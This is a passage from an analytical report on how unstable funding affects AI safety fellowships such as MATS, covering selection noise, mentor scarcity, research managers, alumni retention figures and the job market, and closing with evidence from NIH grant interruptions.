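A few fellowships get thousands of applications per cohort, and Zurek warns that reviewers have very little time for each. *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy* (LawrenceC, 2023) reports that first-round reviewers for Berkeley's leading AI doctoral program are expected to spend about ten minutes on an application. At that speed, one person would need about nine working weeks to read MATS's 2,203 applications.

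Reviewers in a hurry are likely to rely on things they can check quickly, such as test scores, famous employers and references from people they know. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) found that scores on a standard coding test predicted who got into three MATS cohorts, but their correlation with mentors' later ratings was close to zero or slightly negative (−0.11, −0.18 and 0.02). References from AI safety organizations helped applicants get in more than other references did, but were only modestly related to mentors' ratings (MATS, 2026). Rushed reviews may therefore favor people who already have contacts in the field.

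The finding about coding tests also suggests that MATS lost less than it seemed to in 2023, when it couldn't afford to test most applicants. However, a test can screen out people who can't code at all, and the later data cover only people who got in.

A program short of staff can also shift some of the work of selection to its applicants. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025), one person who tracked their time spent 22 hours on an unsuccessful application to MATS, including 13 hours on applications to individual streams and three on a work test. Pivotal estimates that its own application takes two to four hours. Long applications give reviewers more to judge, but they are hardest on people with full-time jobs or children.

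Programs can also save time with software. Zurek reports that most program staff don't trust AI models to review applications, except to reject obvious mismatches. MATS went much further in summer 2026, when it used a language model to score applications at the first two stages and rejected about 1,400 people before any mentor's stream reviewed them. MATS has no mentor ratings for that cohort yet, so it is too early to tell how well the model's scoring worked.

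### How much could careless selection cost?

A simple model gives a sense of what is at stake. Suppose a program scores every applicant and admits the top share, p. Let r be the correlation between the scores and applicants' true ability, so that 1 means perfect scoring and 0 means pure chance. On average, the people admitted will then be r × i(p) standard deviations above the average applicant, where i(p) is the mean score of the top share p of a normal distribution, or bell curve. (Someone one standard deviation above average is better than about 84% of applicants.)

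| Correlation, r | Share admitted, p | i(p) | Average entrant's advantage | Admitted from the ten ablest of 1,000 applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 1.40 | 0.70 | About 7 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1.75 | 0.88 | About 5 |
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.06 | 1.03 | About 4 |
| 0.3 | 5% | 2.06 | 0.62 | About 2 |

Under these assumptions, with 1,000 applicants, a program that reviews carefully and admits 200 gets a stronger average entrant (0.70) than one that rushes and admits 50 (0.62). The smaller cohort is weaker on average if rushed review brings the correlation, r, below about 0.34.

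In the model, scores and ability both follow a bell curve, the program admits strictly by score, and everyone accepts. The same people apply in both cases, and a single number describes ability. The model leaves out what happens after admission, including the main drawback of a large cohort, which is less mentor time per fellow. The fall in r from 0.5 to 0.3 is also an assumption, since nobody has measured how rushing affects a fellowship's selection.

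Both values seem realistic, judging by data from MATS. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (MATS, 2026) compares applications with the ratings mentors later gave. In three successive cohorts, the application data explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings (correlations of about 0.28, 0.58 and 0.51). The true figures could be higher, because the data include only people who got in, and their applications were all fairly strong. They could also be lower, because MATS fitted its formula to only 55 to 67 people per cohort, and a formula based on so few people usually does worse on new applicants. Mentors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of ability, since they mostly reflect one overall impression.

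There is some evidence that less thorough reviews of applicants are worse at predicting mentors' ratings. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* (2026) reports that reviewers' scores for qualities such as research independence and technical skill had a correlation of 0.40 to 0.43 with those ratings. For a simple count of achievements on applicants' résumés, sorted into tiers, the correlation was 0.22 to 0.25. MATS warns against using this comparison to judge its newer process, which draws on much more than the counts. But the comparison suggests how much predictive accuracy a program could lose by replacing reviewers' judgment with a quick tally.

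Spending another 20 minutes reading each of MATS's 2,203 applications would take about 730 hours. At an assumed $55 an hour, that would cost about $40,000, roughly the cost of one additional fellow. If the extra reading raised r even slightly, it would be worth funding one fewer place to pay for it. Finding enough reviewers who can recognize research ability is harder than paying them, and even they may not be able to raise r much. MATS concludes from its own data that choosing among the strongest applicants is largely guesswork.

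No study seems to compare cohorts of one program before and after a budget cut. The closest is MATS's *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* (2026), which covers a period of growth. Mentors' average ratings of fellows stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over the four cohorts from summer 2024 to winter 2025–26, even though MATS also changed how it reviewed applications. This weakly suggests that growth didn't lower the quality of fellows, but mentors may be rating fellows relative to others in the same cohort.

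The same analysis includes publication figures for the winter 2023–24 cohort, which MATS ran on a reduced budget. With its separate groups combined, 33 of 51 alumni (65%) had published something, compared with 76% and 77% for the next two cohorts, which had less time to publish. We would expect a lower rate if the funding shortage did harm, but a gap this size could be due to chance, the cohorts had different mentors, and there is no matching figure for the cohort before the cut.

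### Should programs be selective or open?

Supporters of selective programs argue that a few people produce most of the valuable research, so a program should find those people and give them the best mentors. Many experienced researchers would rather mentor one excellent fellow than several average ones.

AI Safety Camp's organizers think this is a good reason to run MATS but a poor reason to run only programs like it. They say that dismissing all other programs requires believing both that only top talent matters and that selective programs never reject anyone worth accepting. They are unsure about the first belief and find the second absurd.

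In the model, a careful program that admits 5% of applicants still rejects about six of the ten most able applicants. Those rejections are especially worrying if only the very best people matter.

Real judgments of junior researchers seem to be about this unreliable. LawrenceC's post includes figures from an anonymous senior researcher who looked back at first meetings with 60 junior people. The researcher's ratings of their promise had changed by an average of only 0.05 points on a ten-point scale, but the individual changes had a standard deviation of 1.37, which is large when most ratings fell between 5 and 8. The two people who now looked best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average". The numbers are rough because the researcher was guessing at those first impressions years later.

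The post also names people who did well after early setbacks. Scott Emmons was turned down for an internship at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI and later became a doctoral student there. Beth Barnes probably scored below the usual admission threshold on the coding test for MLAB, a machine-learning bootcamp, but got in anyway. Barnes gained a lot of confidence from finding that others there weren't much faster at coding, and went on to run the Alignment Research Center's evaluations project, which became METR. Like Apart's examples of famous rejections, these stories don't show how often selection goes wrong.

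MATS's repeat applicants are better evidence. About a quarter of summer 2026 applicants had applied before, but they made up 86 (46%) of the 188 people whom mentors ranked and whose history is known. Mentors ranked 15.2% of repeat applicants and 6.2% of newcomers, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026). MATS had presumably rejected most of the 86 repeat applicants whom its mentors now wanted.

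Some of these people may have been good enough the first time. Others probably improved, learned how to write a better application, or reapplied because they had come close. An open program is an obvious place to improve. The camp's organizers say that some of its participants later got into MATS, but they haven't said how many, or whether MATS had turned them down before.

Open programs also lose less money when they admit the wrong person. If AI Safety Camp's tenth edition had as many team members as the ninth, it spent about $1,450 on each, so it could take 28 people for what one additional MATS fellow costs. Those 28 would get much less help, and at least one funder doubted the quality of the research leads providing it. Open admission therefore makes most sense for part-time programs that use little of experienced mentors' time. A residential fellowship that gives each person an hour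 or more a week with a leading researcher has good reason to be selective, even if it often picks the wrong people.

This matters most in a bust, when selective programs turn away more near misses and open programs struggle to pay their organizers. Passing on the names of strong rejected applicants would cost little by comparison. Zurek suggests letting people who narrowly missed a place at one program go straight to the second round at another. ML4Good already has seven versions of its rejection letter and puts near misses on a waiting list, and Horizon's career accelerator invites its best rejected applicants to an all-expenses-paid workshop in Washington. Direct referrals would be harder to arrange, because programs would have to trust each other's judgment, and someone who narrowly missed a place at MATS may not suit Astra.

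## Mentors and organizers under uncertain funding

A program needs experienced researchers to supervise its fellows and staff to handle everything else. Most mentors draw a salary from another employer, so they lose little if a program cancels a cohort. Organizers and research managers usually depend on the program's own grants for their pay, so they can lose their income when the funding ends.

### Why supervisors are scarce

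In late 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the kinds of people they needed. MATS picked the organizations from its own knowledge of the field. The organizations included AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks and government bodies. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance draw on fewer interviews.

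The main finding was that too few senior people can supervise juniors. Each can take on only a few juniors before the quality of supervision falls. Once an organization reaches that limit, hiring faster doesn't help, even if it has the money. Employers therefore hire almost exclusively people who need little supervision. Because a bad hire would use up scarce senior time, they mostly rely on having worked with the candidate or on a strong recommendation from a researcher they trust. Some larger organizations instead had senior staff free to supervise but faced internal limits on headcount.

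AI tools may be making the shortage worse. Interviewees said senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it and build on it until someone has to rewrite it all. The interviewees expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years.

MATS calls the report a synthesis of impressions and doesn't say how many of the 23 held each view. MATS also has an interest in the result, since the report concludes that fellowships are crucial to hiring. When a reader asked how well a similar 2024 MATS report had held up, MATS replied that it hadn't expressly checked. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* also finds that senior researchers are scarce, but it relies heavily on these interviews, so its support is only partly independent.

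Growth causes some of the shortage. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from January 2026, Ryan Kidd said the field was growing by about 25% a year. At that rate, at most about half of its people can have worked in it for three years. Kidd also said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling every year. If that lasted three years, no more than one member in 27 would have been there from the start. New members can bring experience from elsewhere, but someone still has to teach them how the team works.

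Somewhat surprisingly, many people volunteer to mentor. MATS had 87 mentor applicants for winter 2024–25 and chose 38. Twelve outside advisors rated the applicants, and MATS generally took those who averaged at least 7 out of 10, plus some rated between 5 and 7 to broaden the research. Some chosen mentors then took fewer scholars than MATS offered. MATS turned to its waiting list but still ended up with 77 scholars instead of the 80 it wanted.

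So MATS has plenty of volunteer mentors but fewer whom its advisors rate highly. Mentoring is also a much smaller commitment than supervising an employee. A researcher who can spare two hours a week for three months may not have time to manage a junior colleague for years, so employers can be short of supervisors while MATS turns volunteers away.

### Who bears the cost of a missing grant

Few mentors seem to take the role for the money. SPAR, a part-time remote program, asks mentors for 2 to 10 hours a week and offers up to $30,000 per project for research expenses, but lists no pay for mentors. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *MARS 3.0 Mentor Application* (2025) offered $30 an hour, plus accommodation and up to about $400 in travel costs for a week in Cambridge. BlueDot Impact pays $250 a session, or about $50 an hour, to mentor a group through a four-session project course. By comparison, Kidd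 thought a junior software engineer at a leading AI company might earn about $350,000 a year, which is roughly $175 an hour.

Losing $30 or $50 an hour is therefore unlikely to drive away a mentor who works at such a company. The loss matters more to a student or independent researcher, who may also be living on a grant and could lose both incomes in the same bust.

Late funding wastes mentors' time. If the organizers of a January cohort cancel in November, mentors lose the hours they spent choosing fellows and have to disappoint the people they chose. But the cancellation also frees the time they would have spent mentoring that winter. When MATS surveyed its mentors in winter 2023–24, about three-quarters said mentoring took time from projects they were already pursuing. A cancelled cohort might speed up their research, and some might then decide not to mentor again.

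Nobody appears to have measured whether that happens, and programs don't routinely publish how many mentors return. The best available figure comes from MATS, where seven of the 23 mentors in winter 2023–24 had mentored before. The previous summer's program had 15 mentors, so at most 47% of them returned that winter. The others weren't necessarily unhappy, because MATS selects mentors afresh each time and some may have skipped only one cohort. Disappointment may still have kept some from returning, since far fewer mentors said the program had advanced their own research agenda than had expected it to. MATS attributed that gap mainly to first-time mentors expecting too much from ten weeks.

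A change of funder can also affect which mentors a program chooses. In 2023, MATS said its mentor portfolio was "somewhat conditioned on the preferences of our funders". It largely agreed with those preferences, but wanted more funders so it could support more speculative research. If such a program loses one funder and finds another, it may have to replace some mentors even if the number of places stays the same.

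Organizers have much more to lose. Kairos' *SPAR Part-Time Contractor* (2025) advertised a job of at least seven hours a week from late October, with a contract that could end with the cohort that December or continue through the next one. This limits what Kairos owes if money runs out, but a contractor who needs the income has to look for other work before knowing whether the job will continue. A full-time organizer with rent to pay can't wait long for a late grant either. AI Safety Camp's organizers were able to wait only by working unpaid.

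They are hard to replace. 80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026) calls research management a substantial bottleneck, partly because people who care about AI safety usually want to do research themselves. Zurek adds that running an organization often brings no more pay or status than technical research. Insecure funding makes these jobs even less attractive.

Organizers have written little about leaving because of money. AI Safety Camp's coordinator left after the camp froze salaries in 2023, but most other public accounts give different reasons or none. *About my Job* describes how Cameron, a research manager in MATS's London office, joined MATS at the start of 2025 and later left for the UK AI Security Institute. Cameron calls leaving one of their toughest choices and doesn't mention funding. MATS had general support by then, so even a well-funded program can lose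 experienced staff. People who did leave over money may prefer not to write about it if they expect to apply to the same funders again.

### How many future mentors does a cancelled cohort cost?

Cancelling a cohort may also leave the field with fewer mentors later. Suppose 80% of a cohort of 100 fellows would stay in the field, and 10% of those would be able to mentor three years later. If each of these eight mentors took two fellows a year, cancelling the cohort would remove 16 places a year from then on.

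The 80% matches what MATS reports for its 446 alumni, though Zurek suspects the share is lower for short or remote programs. The 10% is a guess, but some alumni do become mentors. Kidd's interview mentions at least three who have mentored for MATS: Jesse Hoogland, Paul Riechers and Marius Hobbhahn. A fourth, Joseph Bloom, was a fellow in the winter of 2023–24, when MATS was short of money, and later mentored at another program, LASR, according to MATS.

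MATS could easily test the guess. About 150 people had been through its program by the end of summer 2023, so the model predicts that about 12 of them were able to mentor by summer 2026. MATS could count how many of the 150 have become its mentors, although this would miss those who mentor elsewhere.

The model's result depends heavily on what the participants would have done without the program. If half of them would have entered the field anyway and become equally good mentors, the cancellation means four fewer mentors and eight fewer places a year. The result also depends on how long people keep mentoring. The table compares a case where mentors never stop with one where half of them stop each year.

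| Would have entered anyway | Mentors who stop each year | Mentors lost | Places lost in the first year | Places lost over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 8 | 16 | 160 |
| Half | None | 4 | 8 | 80 |
| None | Half | 8 | 16 | About 32 |
| Half | Half | 4 | 8 | About 16 |
| All | Either | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ten-year period starts when the first of these people would have begun mentoring. The losses range from nothing to more than the 100 places in the original cohort. If the program only postpones the cohort by a year, the future mentors arrive a year late, so the field loses the 16 places in the first row once instead of every year.

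In the model, a missing mentor means fewer places, but this isn't always true. MATS turns volunteers away, so if one of its mentors had never entered the field, it could probably have found another, perhaps with a somewhat lower rating. The quality of supervision would then have fallen, rather than the number of places. Missing mentors reduce the number of places mainly when a program has run out of people it trusts, which is more likely in a boom.

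On the other hand, the model leaves out the roughly 1.3 mentors that the 16 fellows lost each year would have produced three years later. It also omits what current mentors learn by mentoring. One MATS mentor said that the winter program had advanced their progress as a mentor by three to six months, and that they would take two or three interns the next summer instead of one or two. Cancelling a cohort can therefore reduce the supply of supervision within months.

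### When a boom stretches supervision

In a boom, programs can pay for more fellows within months, but training more mentors takes years. For its autumn 2026 program, MATS (2026) advertised mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Redwood Research, a nonprofit. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, which runs fellowships in Massachusetts, draws on the same four employers, as well as METR and local universities. Anthropic's and OpenAI's own fellowships need some of the same people. MATS also has to ask them more often, because it now runs three cohorts a year.

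New programs can persuade more people to mentor, but some only shift mentors from one program to another. Constellation ran the Astra Fellowship at the same time as MATS's winter 2023–24 program, and some MATS mentors said they would otherwise have mentored for a different program.

Employers also compete for these researchers' time. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that some people at OpenAI manage 10 to 20 others, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18 direct reports. Meeting with each of 18 people for half an hour a week takes nine hours, not counting time to read their work. Evan Hubinger, whom Kidd considers probably MATS's most important mentor for people starting new lines of research, wasn't going to mentor in the next program because he lacked time. If a company hires many fellows, its senior researchers may have less time to train the next ones.

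Demand for mentors can grow quickly. SPAR listed 46 projects in spring 2025 and more than 130 a year later. It can grow this fast partly because it accepts mentors with about as much research experience as a late-stage doctoral student or a MATS fellow, even if they have never mentored before. Someone could go from being supervised at MATS to supervising at SPAR within months. By this standard, far more than 10% of the model's 80 remaining fellows could mentor, and much sooner. But they might not be able to give the guidance, or the trusted recommendation, that employers told Teichman they wanted.

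It is less clear that supervision has become scarce. At MATS, the typical scholar shared a mentor with one other person in summer 2024 and with two others the following winter. By summer 2026, MATS had nearly as many mentors as fellows, though it may have accepted less experienced mentors to reach that ratio. It doesn't appear to have published ratings that would show whether supervision has improved or worsened.

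Scholars can also get little supervision without a boom. In winter 2023–24, the median scholar said their mentor spent two hours a week communicating with them, but one remote scholar had only 20 to 30 minutes a week near the end. That scholar mostly used the time to report progress and got help from other people instead.

### Do research managers help?

The most common response to the shortage is to hire research managers for the parts of supervision that don't require a leading researcher, as MATS began doing in 2023. Cameron met with each scholar for about half an hour a week and spent another hour or so per scholar reading drafts, writing up notes for mentors, helping with grant and job applications, and sorting out practical problems.

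Several organizations are hiring research managers. CBAI's *Research Manager, AI Safety* offered $100,000 to $145,000 a year for a job that is about 70% research management and the rest running programs. MATS has enough research managers to need another layer of management, and its *Senior Research Manager* describes a post that starts with leading three or four of them. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a vast scale, uses the role differently. Its *Open Position* advertises for a research manager to be the main source of regular support for researchers who have no line manager.

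The best evidence that research managers are worth paying for comes from MATS's surveys in winter 2023–24, which asked people how large a grant would have been as valuable to them as the research management they received. The scholars' answers added up to about $96,000 and the mentors' to $88,000. Giving 63 scholars an hour and a half a week for ten weeks takes 945 hours, which would cost roughly $47,000 to $69,000 at CBAI's salaries. Even if administration doubled that cost, the combined value to scholars and mentors would exceed it, provided that people can put a sensible price on such help. A few high answers raised the totals, since the scholars' mean answer was $1,711 and their median was $1,000.

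Research managers don't seem to save mentors enough time to take many more fellows. The median mentor saved four hours that winter, less than half of the ten or more that an extra fellow would need. Research managers probably help mainly by improving the support that fellows get. More than half of the mentors who answered said they probably wouldn't have found time to provide that support themselves. Nobody seems to have compared similar fellows with and without a research manager to see who did better afterwards.

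Sources also disagree somewhat about who can be a good research manager. 80,000 Hours says that project managers and executive coaches can be excellent at it without being great researchers. Cameron, who had spent ten years building software products in finance, thinks a broad understanding of the research matters more than deep technical knowledge. But 40% of the MATS mentors with research managers thought theirs would benefit from more research experience. If most mentors come to insist on more research experience, programs will be recruiting research managers from the small group of people who could be mentors themselves.

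A research manager also can't easily replace a mentor's recommendation. In a 2025 alumni survey analyzed by MATS (2026), 21 people said a reference from their mentor helped them, while 13 said one-to-one support from staff did. The survey overrepresents successful alumni, but the difference fits what employers told Teichman. Some employers suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow, covering qualities such as research judgment, speed and independence. This would take each mentor little time and make their existing supervision more useful to employers. It would also cost a program almost nothing, so it could continue through a bust.

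## What happens to fellows after the program ends

Fellows need a job, a grant or another fellowship within months of finishing, but funders often decided to pay for their training a year or more earlier. A program can therefore recruit fellows when funding is plentiful and graduate them after it has fallen, when fewer organizations are hiring and a mentor's recommendation is less useful.

A fellow whose place in MATS's January 2027 cohort depends on money raised in spring 2026 will finish the main program in April 2027. With an extension of 6 to 12 months, the fellow won't need other income until late 2027 or spring 2028, up to two years after the funding decision. A similar delay probably affected scholars in 2022. Open Philanthropy paid for MATS's summer cohort that April, when money was plentiful, and for its London extension in October. The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) raised its funding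 bar at the end of the year, just as these scholars would have been looking for their next grant.

An extension can also support fellows through a short bust. In its call for summer 2026 applicants, MATS (2025) reported that about 75% of fellows continue into its extension. MATS accepts roughly 80% of those who apply to the extension, so if both figures describe the same cohorts, more than 90% of fellows apply. In winter 2023–24, 50 of 63 fellows applied.

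### A cohort that graduated during a shortage

The winter 2023–24 MATS cohort offers the best evidence of how a funding shortage affects graduates. At the beginning and end of the program, MATS gave scholars a checklist of possible obstacles to a successful research career in AI safety. The share who ticked funding had fallen during the summer 2023 program, but this time it rose, while the shares for most other obstacles fell. According to the winter retrospective, funding ended up second only to publication record, which over 60% of scholars ticked. The checklist did not measure how serious each obstacle was for them.

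MATS suggested that fewer mentors had hired their scholars straight after the program. It also pointed out that scholars had just received a grant when they first answered, so they were thinking less about money. But this was presumably also true in summer 2023, so it can't explain why the result changed. The wider funding shortage may have contributed.

At the start of the program, 69% of scholars felt unconfident about submitting a grant proposal, and by the end 82% felt confident. Of the 42 who applied to LTFF to pay for the extension, 30 succeeded, and another five already had grants. So even when funding was scarce, most applicants got a few more months of it.

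Finding lasting work was harder. MATS followed up with 18 of the 36 extension scholars in December 2024, about five months after the extension ended. Eleven were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some related work and three were unemployed. Six of the 18 were independent researchers, who typically live on grants, and four were doing PhDs. Only one had a job at a technical safety organization, although MATS elsewhere counts about three at "established" organizations. Three is a small number, but MATS had chosen these scholars for their research plans and their mentors' endorsements, and the other 18 may have done worse.

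MATS mentors thought 23 of the 56 scholars they assessed could get an offer from an AI company's safety team within a year. Yet in the follow-up, MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a leading AI company's safety team and succeeded. One person joined such a company in a technical role outside safety. The follow-up would have missed anyone hired straight after the main program, and the mentors were judging scholars' ability rather than the number of openings. MATS attributed the unemployment partly to a shortage of positions for the number of researchers, weak backup plans and uneven skills.

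### Why the 80% figure is hard to interpret

MATS reports that 80% of alumni who finished before 2025 work in AI safety or security, and that 10% have co-founded active AI safety startups. The best-known figure for the whole field, also about 80%, comes from Clay's *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, which compiled 647 LinkedIn profiles of participants and alumni from nine fellowships, including MATS, Pivotal, Apart and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

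Clay calls the 80% figure directional, and produced it quickly, partly with AI tools and without a formal definition of working in AI safety. When a reader asked how many alumni worked at leading AI companies outside their safety teams, Clay estimated about 30, or 4.5%. The profiles cover only a third to a half of all alumni, because Clay could include only people who mention their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who left the field have less reason to mention it.

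A rough check suggests the 80% figure can't apply to all participants. If 647 profiles are a third to a half of the total, the nine fellowships have had about 1,300 to 1,900 participants, and 80% of them would be roughly 1,000 to 1,550 people. But *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts the entire field at about 1,100 full-time equivalents, including many people who never did a fellowship. Either the alumni outside the 647 profiles stay in the field at a much lower rate, or Clay counted students and part-time workers whom the other estimate leaves out.

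Missing replies cause a similar problem in surveys. In MATS's 2024 survey of its first four cohorts, 78% of respondents were working on alignment, but only 72 people replied, 46% of those eligible. The true share could be anywhere from 36%, if no nonrespondents were working on alignment, to 90%, if all of them were. The 78% also combines 49% who had jobs or internships with 29% who were doing independent research, many of whom would lose their income if grants ended. One respondent had spent years applying for safety jobs and had found short-term grants too stressful.

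The group being measured can change too. MATS's summer 2026 advertisement drops the "before 2025" condition and applies the 80% figure to all 446 alumni. Only about 270 people had finished before 2025, so 80% of all alumni is about 140 more people than 80% of the earlier group. Both claims might be true, but fellows in a funded extension are working on AI safety while MATS still pays them, so including recent cohorts is little help in measuring how many fellows find jobs. The categories in MATS's 2025 alumni survey must also overlap or contain errors, because 94% of the 18 respondents from the latest extension group count as working at an AI safety organization and 100% at a leading AI company.

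Other programs publish even less about their methods. Thomas-Walters (2026) audited 17 programs in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* and found only two that gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. LASR Labs gives its 90% figure only in recruitment posts. Talos, a governance fellowship, reports in an appeal for donations that 58 of its 83 alumni work in the field. BlueDot says 25% of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months but does not define the term.

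Even a perfect count of alumni wouldn't show how many entered the field because of a program. When MATS's winter 2023–24 program began, 37% of its scholars said they would otherwise have spent the winter on alignment research, mostly without a mentor. If all of them would have stayed in the field without MATS and none of the other scholars would have joined it, a retention rate of 80% would mean that MATS added 43 people to the field for every 100 it trained. MATS would have added fewer if some of the scholars who would otherwise have been in technology jobs or classes that winter would have joined the field later anyway.

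### Comparing fellows with near misses

None of the 17 programs in Thomas-Walters's audit had published a comparison of fellows with rejected applicants, although all score applications and keep contact details. Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff. The two groups should be about equally able, so a later difference between them would mostly reflect the program. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the admission decision, which researchers can often check on LinkedIn without a survey. Programs would need applicants' consent or another legal basis for using their data.

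One cohort would be too small. If 80% of fellows and 60% of near misses worked in the field, a study would need about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If 70% of near misses did, it would need about 290 in each group. MATS had 63 people on its waiting list in summer 2026, so several programs would have to pool their data, or one program would have to combine many cohorts.

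Applicants who were narrowly rejected may also apply again, and MATS gets many returning applicants. If many people in the comparison group later do MATS or another fellowship, the study would measure the effect of a delay or a second-choice program instead of the effect of having no training.

In the comments on the audit, someone who had worked with ML4Good objected that a bootcamp's best three participants may have more impact than the other 12 combined, and that a study of people near the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar concern from another commenter that the strongest applicants are also the most likely to find their own way into the field. Nobody in the discussion offered data to settle this. But people near the cutoff are usually the ones who gain or lose a place when a budget changes, so studying them would measure the effect that matters most for boom-and-bust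 funding.

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the program's main goal is to get talented people into safety careers faster, even if they would have arrived eventually. Comparing fellows with near misses could test that as well, if the study recorded how long each person took to find a first job. Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving has investigated MATS's impact in detail several times but has never published the results. He thought the downsides of randomly assigning places would be too great, because mentors volunteer their time and want to choose the best fellows. Thomas-Walters's design avoids this problem because it uses admissions decisions that programs have already made.

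The audit quickly led ML4Good, which was not among the 17, to publish an impact assessment with a response rate and a full cost per outcome. ML4Good plans to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

### More graduates than jobs

| Full-time equivalents in AI safety | 2022 | 2025 | Average increase per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 300 | 600 | 100 |
| Non-technical | 100 | 500 | About 133 |
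| Total | 400 | 1,100 | About 233 |

These estimates come from *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The 2,000 to 2,500 people expected to finish fellowships in 2026 are about nine to eleven times the average yearly increase in positions. Growth has been closer to exponential, at about 40% a year. At that rate, the field would add about 440 positions in the next year, enough for only about one in five of those graduates.

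The real gap is smaller because some fellows return to a PhD or an existing job, some complete two programs in a year, and people who leave the field create vacancies. Companies can also hire their own fellows, and Anthropic says it hired over 40% of its first cohort. Alumni also create jobs by founding organizations. Marius Hobbhahn says Apollo Research, which now employs safety researchers, wouldn't exist without MATS. Still, giving 80% of this year's graduates full-time work in the field would take 1,600 to 2,000 places, more than the field's entire 2025 workforce.

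Funding alone could cover many of those places, but only if it continued every year. At Holton's figure of $80,000 per researcher per year, supporting 1,600 to 2,000 people would cost $128–160 million annually. Coefficient Giving's technical safety team gave away a little over $140 million in all of 2025.

Advertised jobs seem to favor experienced people. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open roles at eight AI safety organizations on 17 June 2026. About four were open to people early in their careers, and about 32 had explicitly senior titles. Only 11 stated a minimum amount of experience, and the median minimum was four years. The sample is small, and it misses jobs that organizations fill through their networks, which may include many of the jobs that go to fellows.

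80,000 Hours' *Understanding trends in our AI job postings* (2025) is more encouraging. On its job board, which covers many more employers than the snapshot, roles for junior and mid-career people were the most common and had grown the most. But it found fewer entry-level jobs, and it defines junior as one to four years of experience, whereas the snapshot counts a job as early-career only if it asks for no more than two years or has a title such as "intern" or "fellow". A job that requires three years could therefore count as junior on the job board but not as early-career in the snapshot.

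AI tools may soon change which graduates employers want. In interviews John Teichman conducted for MATS Research in late 2025, technical employers still strongly preferred "iterators", who quickly run experiments within an existing research agenda. Most of these employers expected "connectors", who create new lines of research, to become more valuable within two years as AI takes over more of the daily experimental work. A fellow who starts in January 2027 and stays for a long extension would be looking for work after those two years, and may therefore need to show independent judgment, which employers said a three-month project is often too short to reveal.

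### From one fellowship to the next

Graduates who can't find a job can sometimes do another fellowship. Clay found that 139 of the 647 people (21.5%) had done at least one other, either before or after the one for which Clay counted them. The rates for the larger programs vary a lot:

| Fellowship | Profiles | Did another before | Did another after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
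| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |
| All nine programs | 647 | 12.4% | 11.1% |

The true rates are probably higher, because people tend to leave less competitive programs off their LinkedIn profiles, and some in the sample were still in their fellowship and hadn't had a chance to do another. MATS's low figure may reflect its prestige, as Clay suggests, but its extension probably contributes too. Someone who stays at MATS for another year has much less need for a second fellowship elsewhere, and Clay doesn't count the extension as a second fellowship.

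Clay thought it inefficient for more than a tenth of alumni to do another program at a similar level. One reader disagreed, arguing that a fellowship combines mentorship with money for changing careers, and that some people need six months instead of three. Moving from Apart's remote fellowship to a full-time one, for example, could be progress. Repeating a fellowship for lack of an alternative is more worrying. In the survey near the end of MATS's 2024 extension, at least one scholar wondered whether doing MATS again was their best realistic option.

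If 11% of this year's graduates did another fellowship, they would take about 220 to 275 places that could have gone to newcomers. While programs are growing, these places can hide a shortage of jobs, because people moving between fellowships still count as working in AI safety. In a bust, graduates without jobs would lose two fallbacks at once, repeat fellowships and grants for independent research. It isn't known whether people repeat fellowships more often when jobs are scarce. LinkedIn profiles usually include dates, so Clay's dataset could show whether people who graduated during the 2023 shortage were more likely to do another fellowship than 2024 graduates.

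## Evidence from interrupted funding in biomedical research

AI safety programs have trained too few people to show clearly how unstable funding affects careers. US biomedical research is far larger and also depends heavily on one funder, the federal National Institutes of Health (NIH), which has an annual budget of about $40 billion. NIH money often arrives late, and universities record whom each grant pays, so economists have been able to track the staff of labs whose funding was interrupted.

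### What a late renewal does to people

The standard NIH grant, the R01, usually lasts four or five years and is large enough to run an independent lab. Before it ends, the head of the lab applies to renew it. The new money may arrive as soon as the old money runs out, or weeks or months later, for instance because Congress hasn't passed a budget.

In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) counted a funding gap of more than 30 days as an interruption. They linked universities' grant payment records to earnings and tax records, which show whether people later had a US job and what it paid. They used the 2020 census to help distinguish people who had stopped working from people who had left the country.

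They couldn't just compare a lab's staff before and after a gap, because some people leave at the end of a grant anyway. So they used a method called difference-in-differences:

effect = (change in interrupted labs) − (change in labs with continuous funding)

If both kinds of lab normally lose the same share of people when a grant ends, the subtraction leaves only the extra departures in the interrupted labs. It also removes any fixed difference between the two groups, but not a difference that was already growing. If NIH was slowest to renew declining labs, the estimated effect of the delay would include some departures that would have happened anyway.

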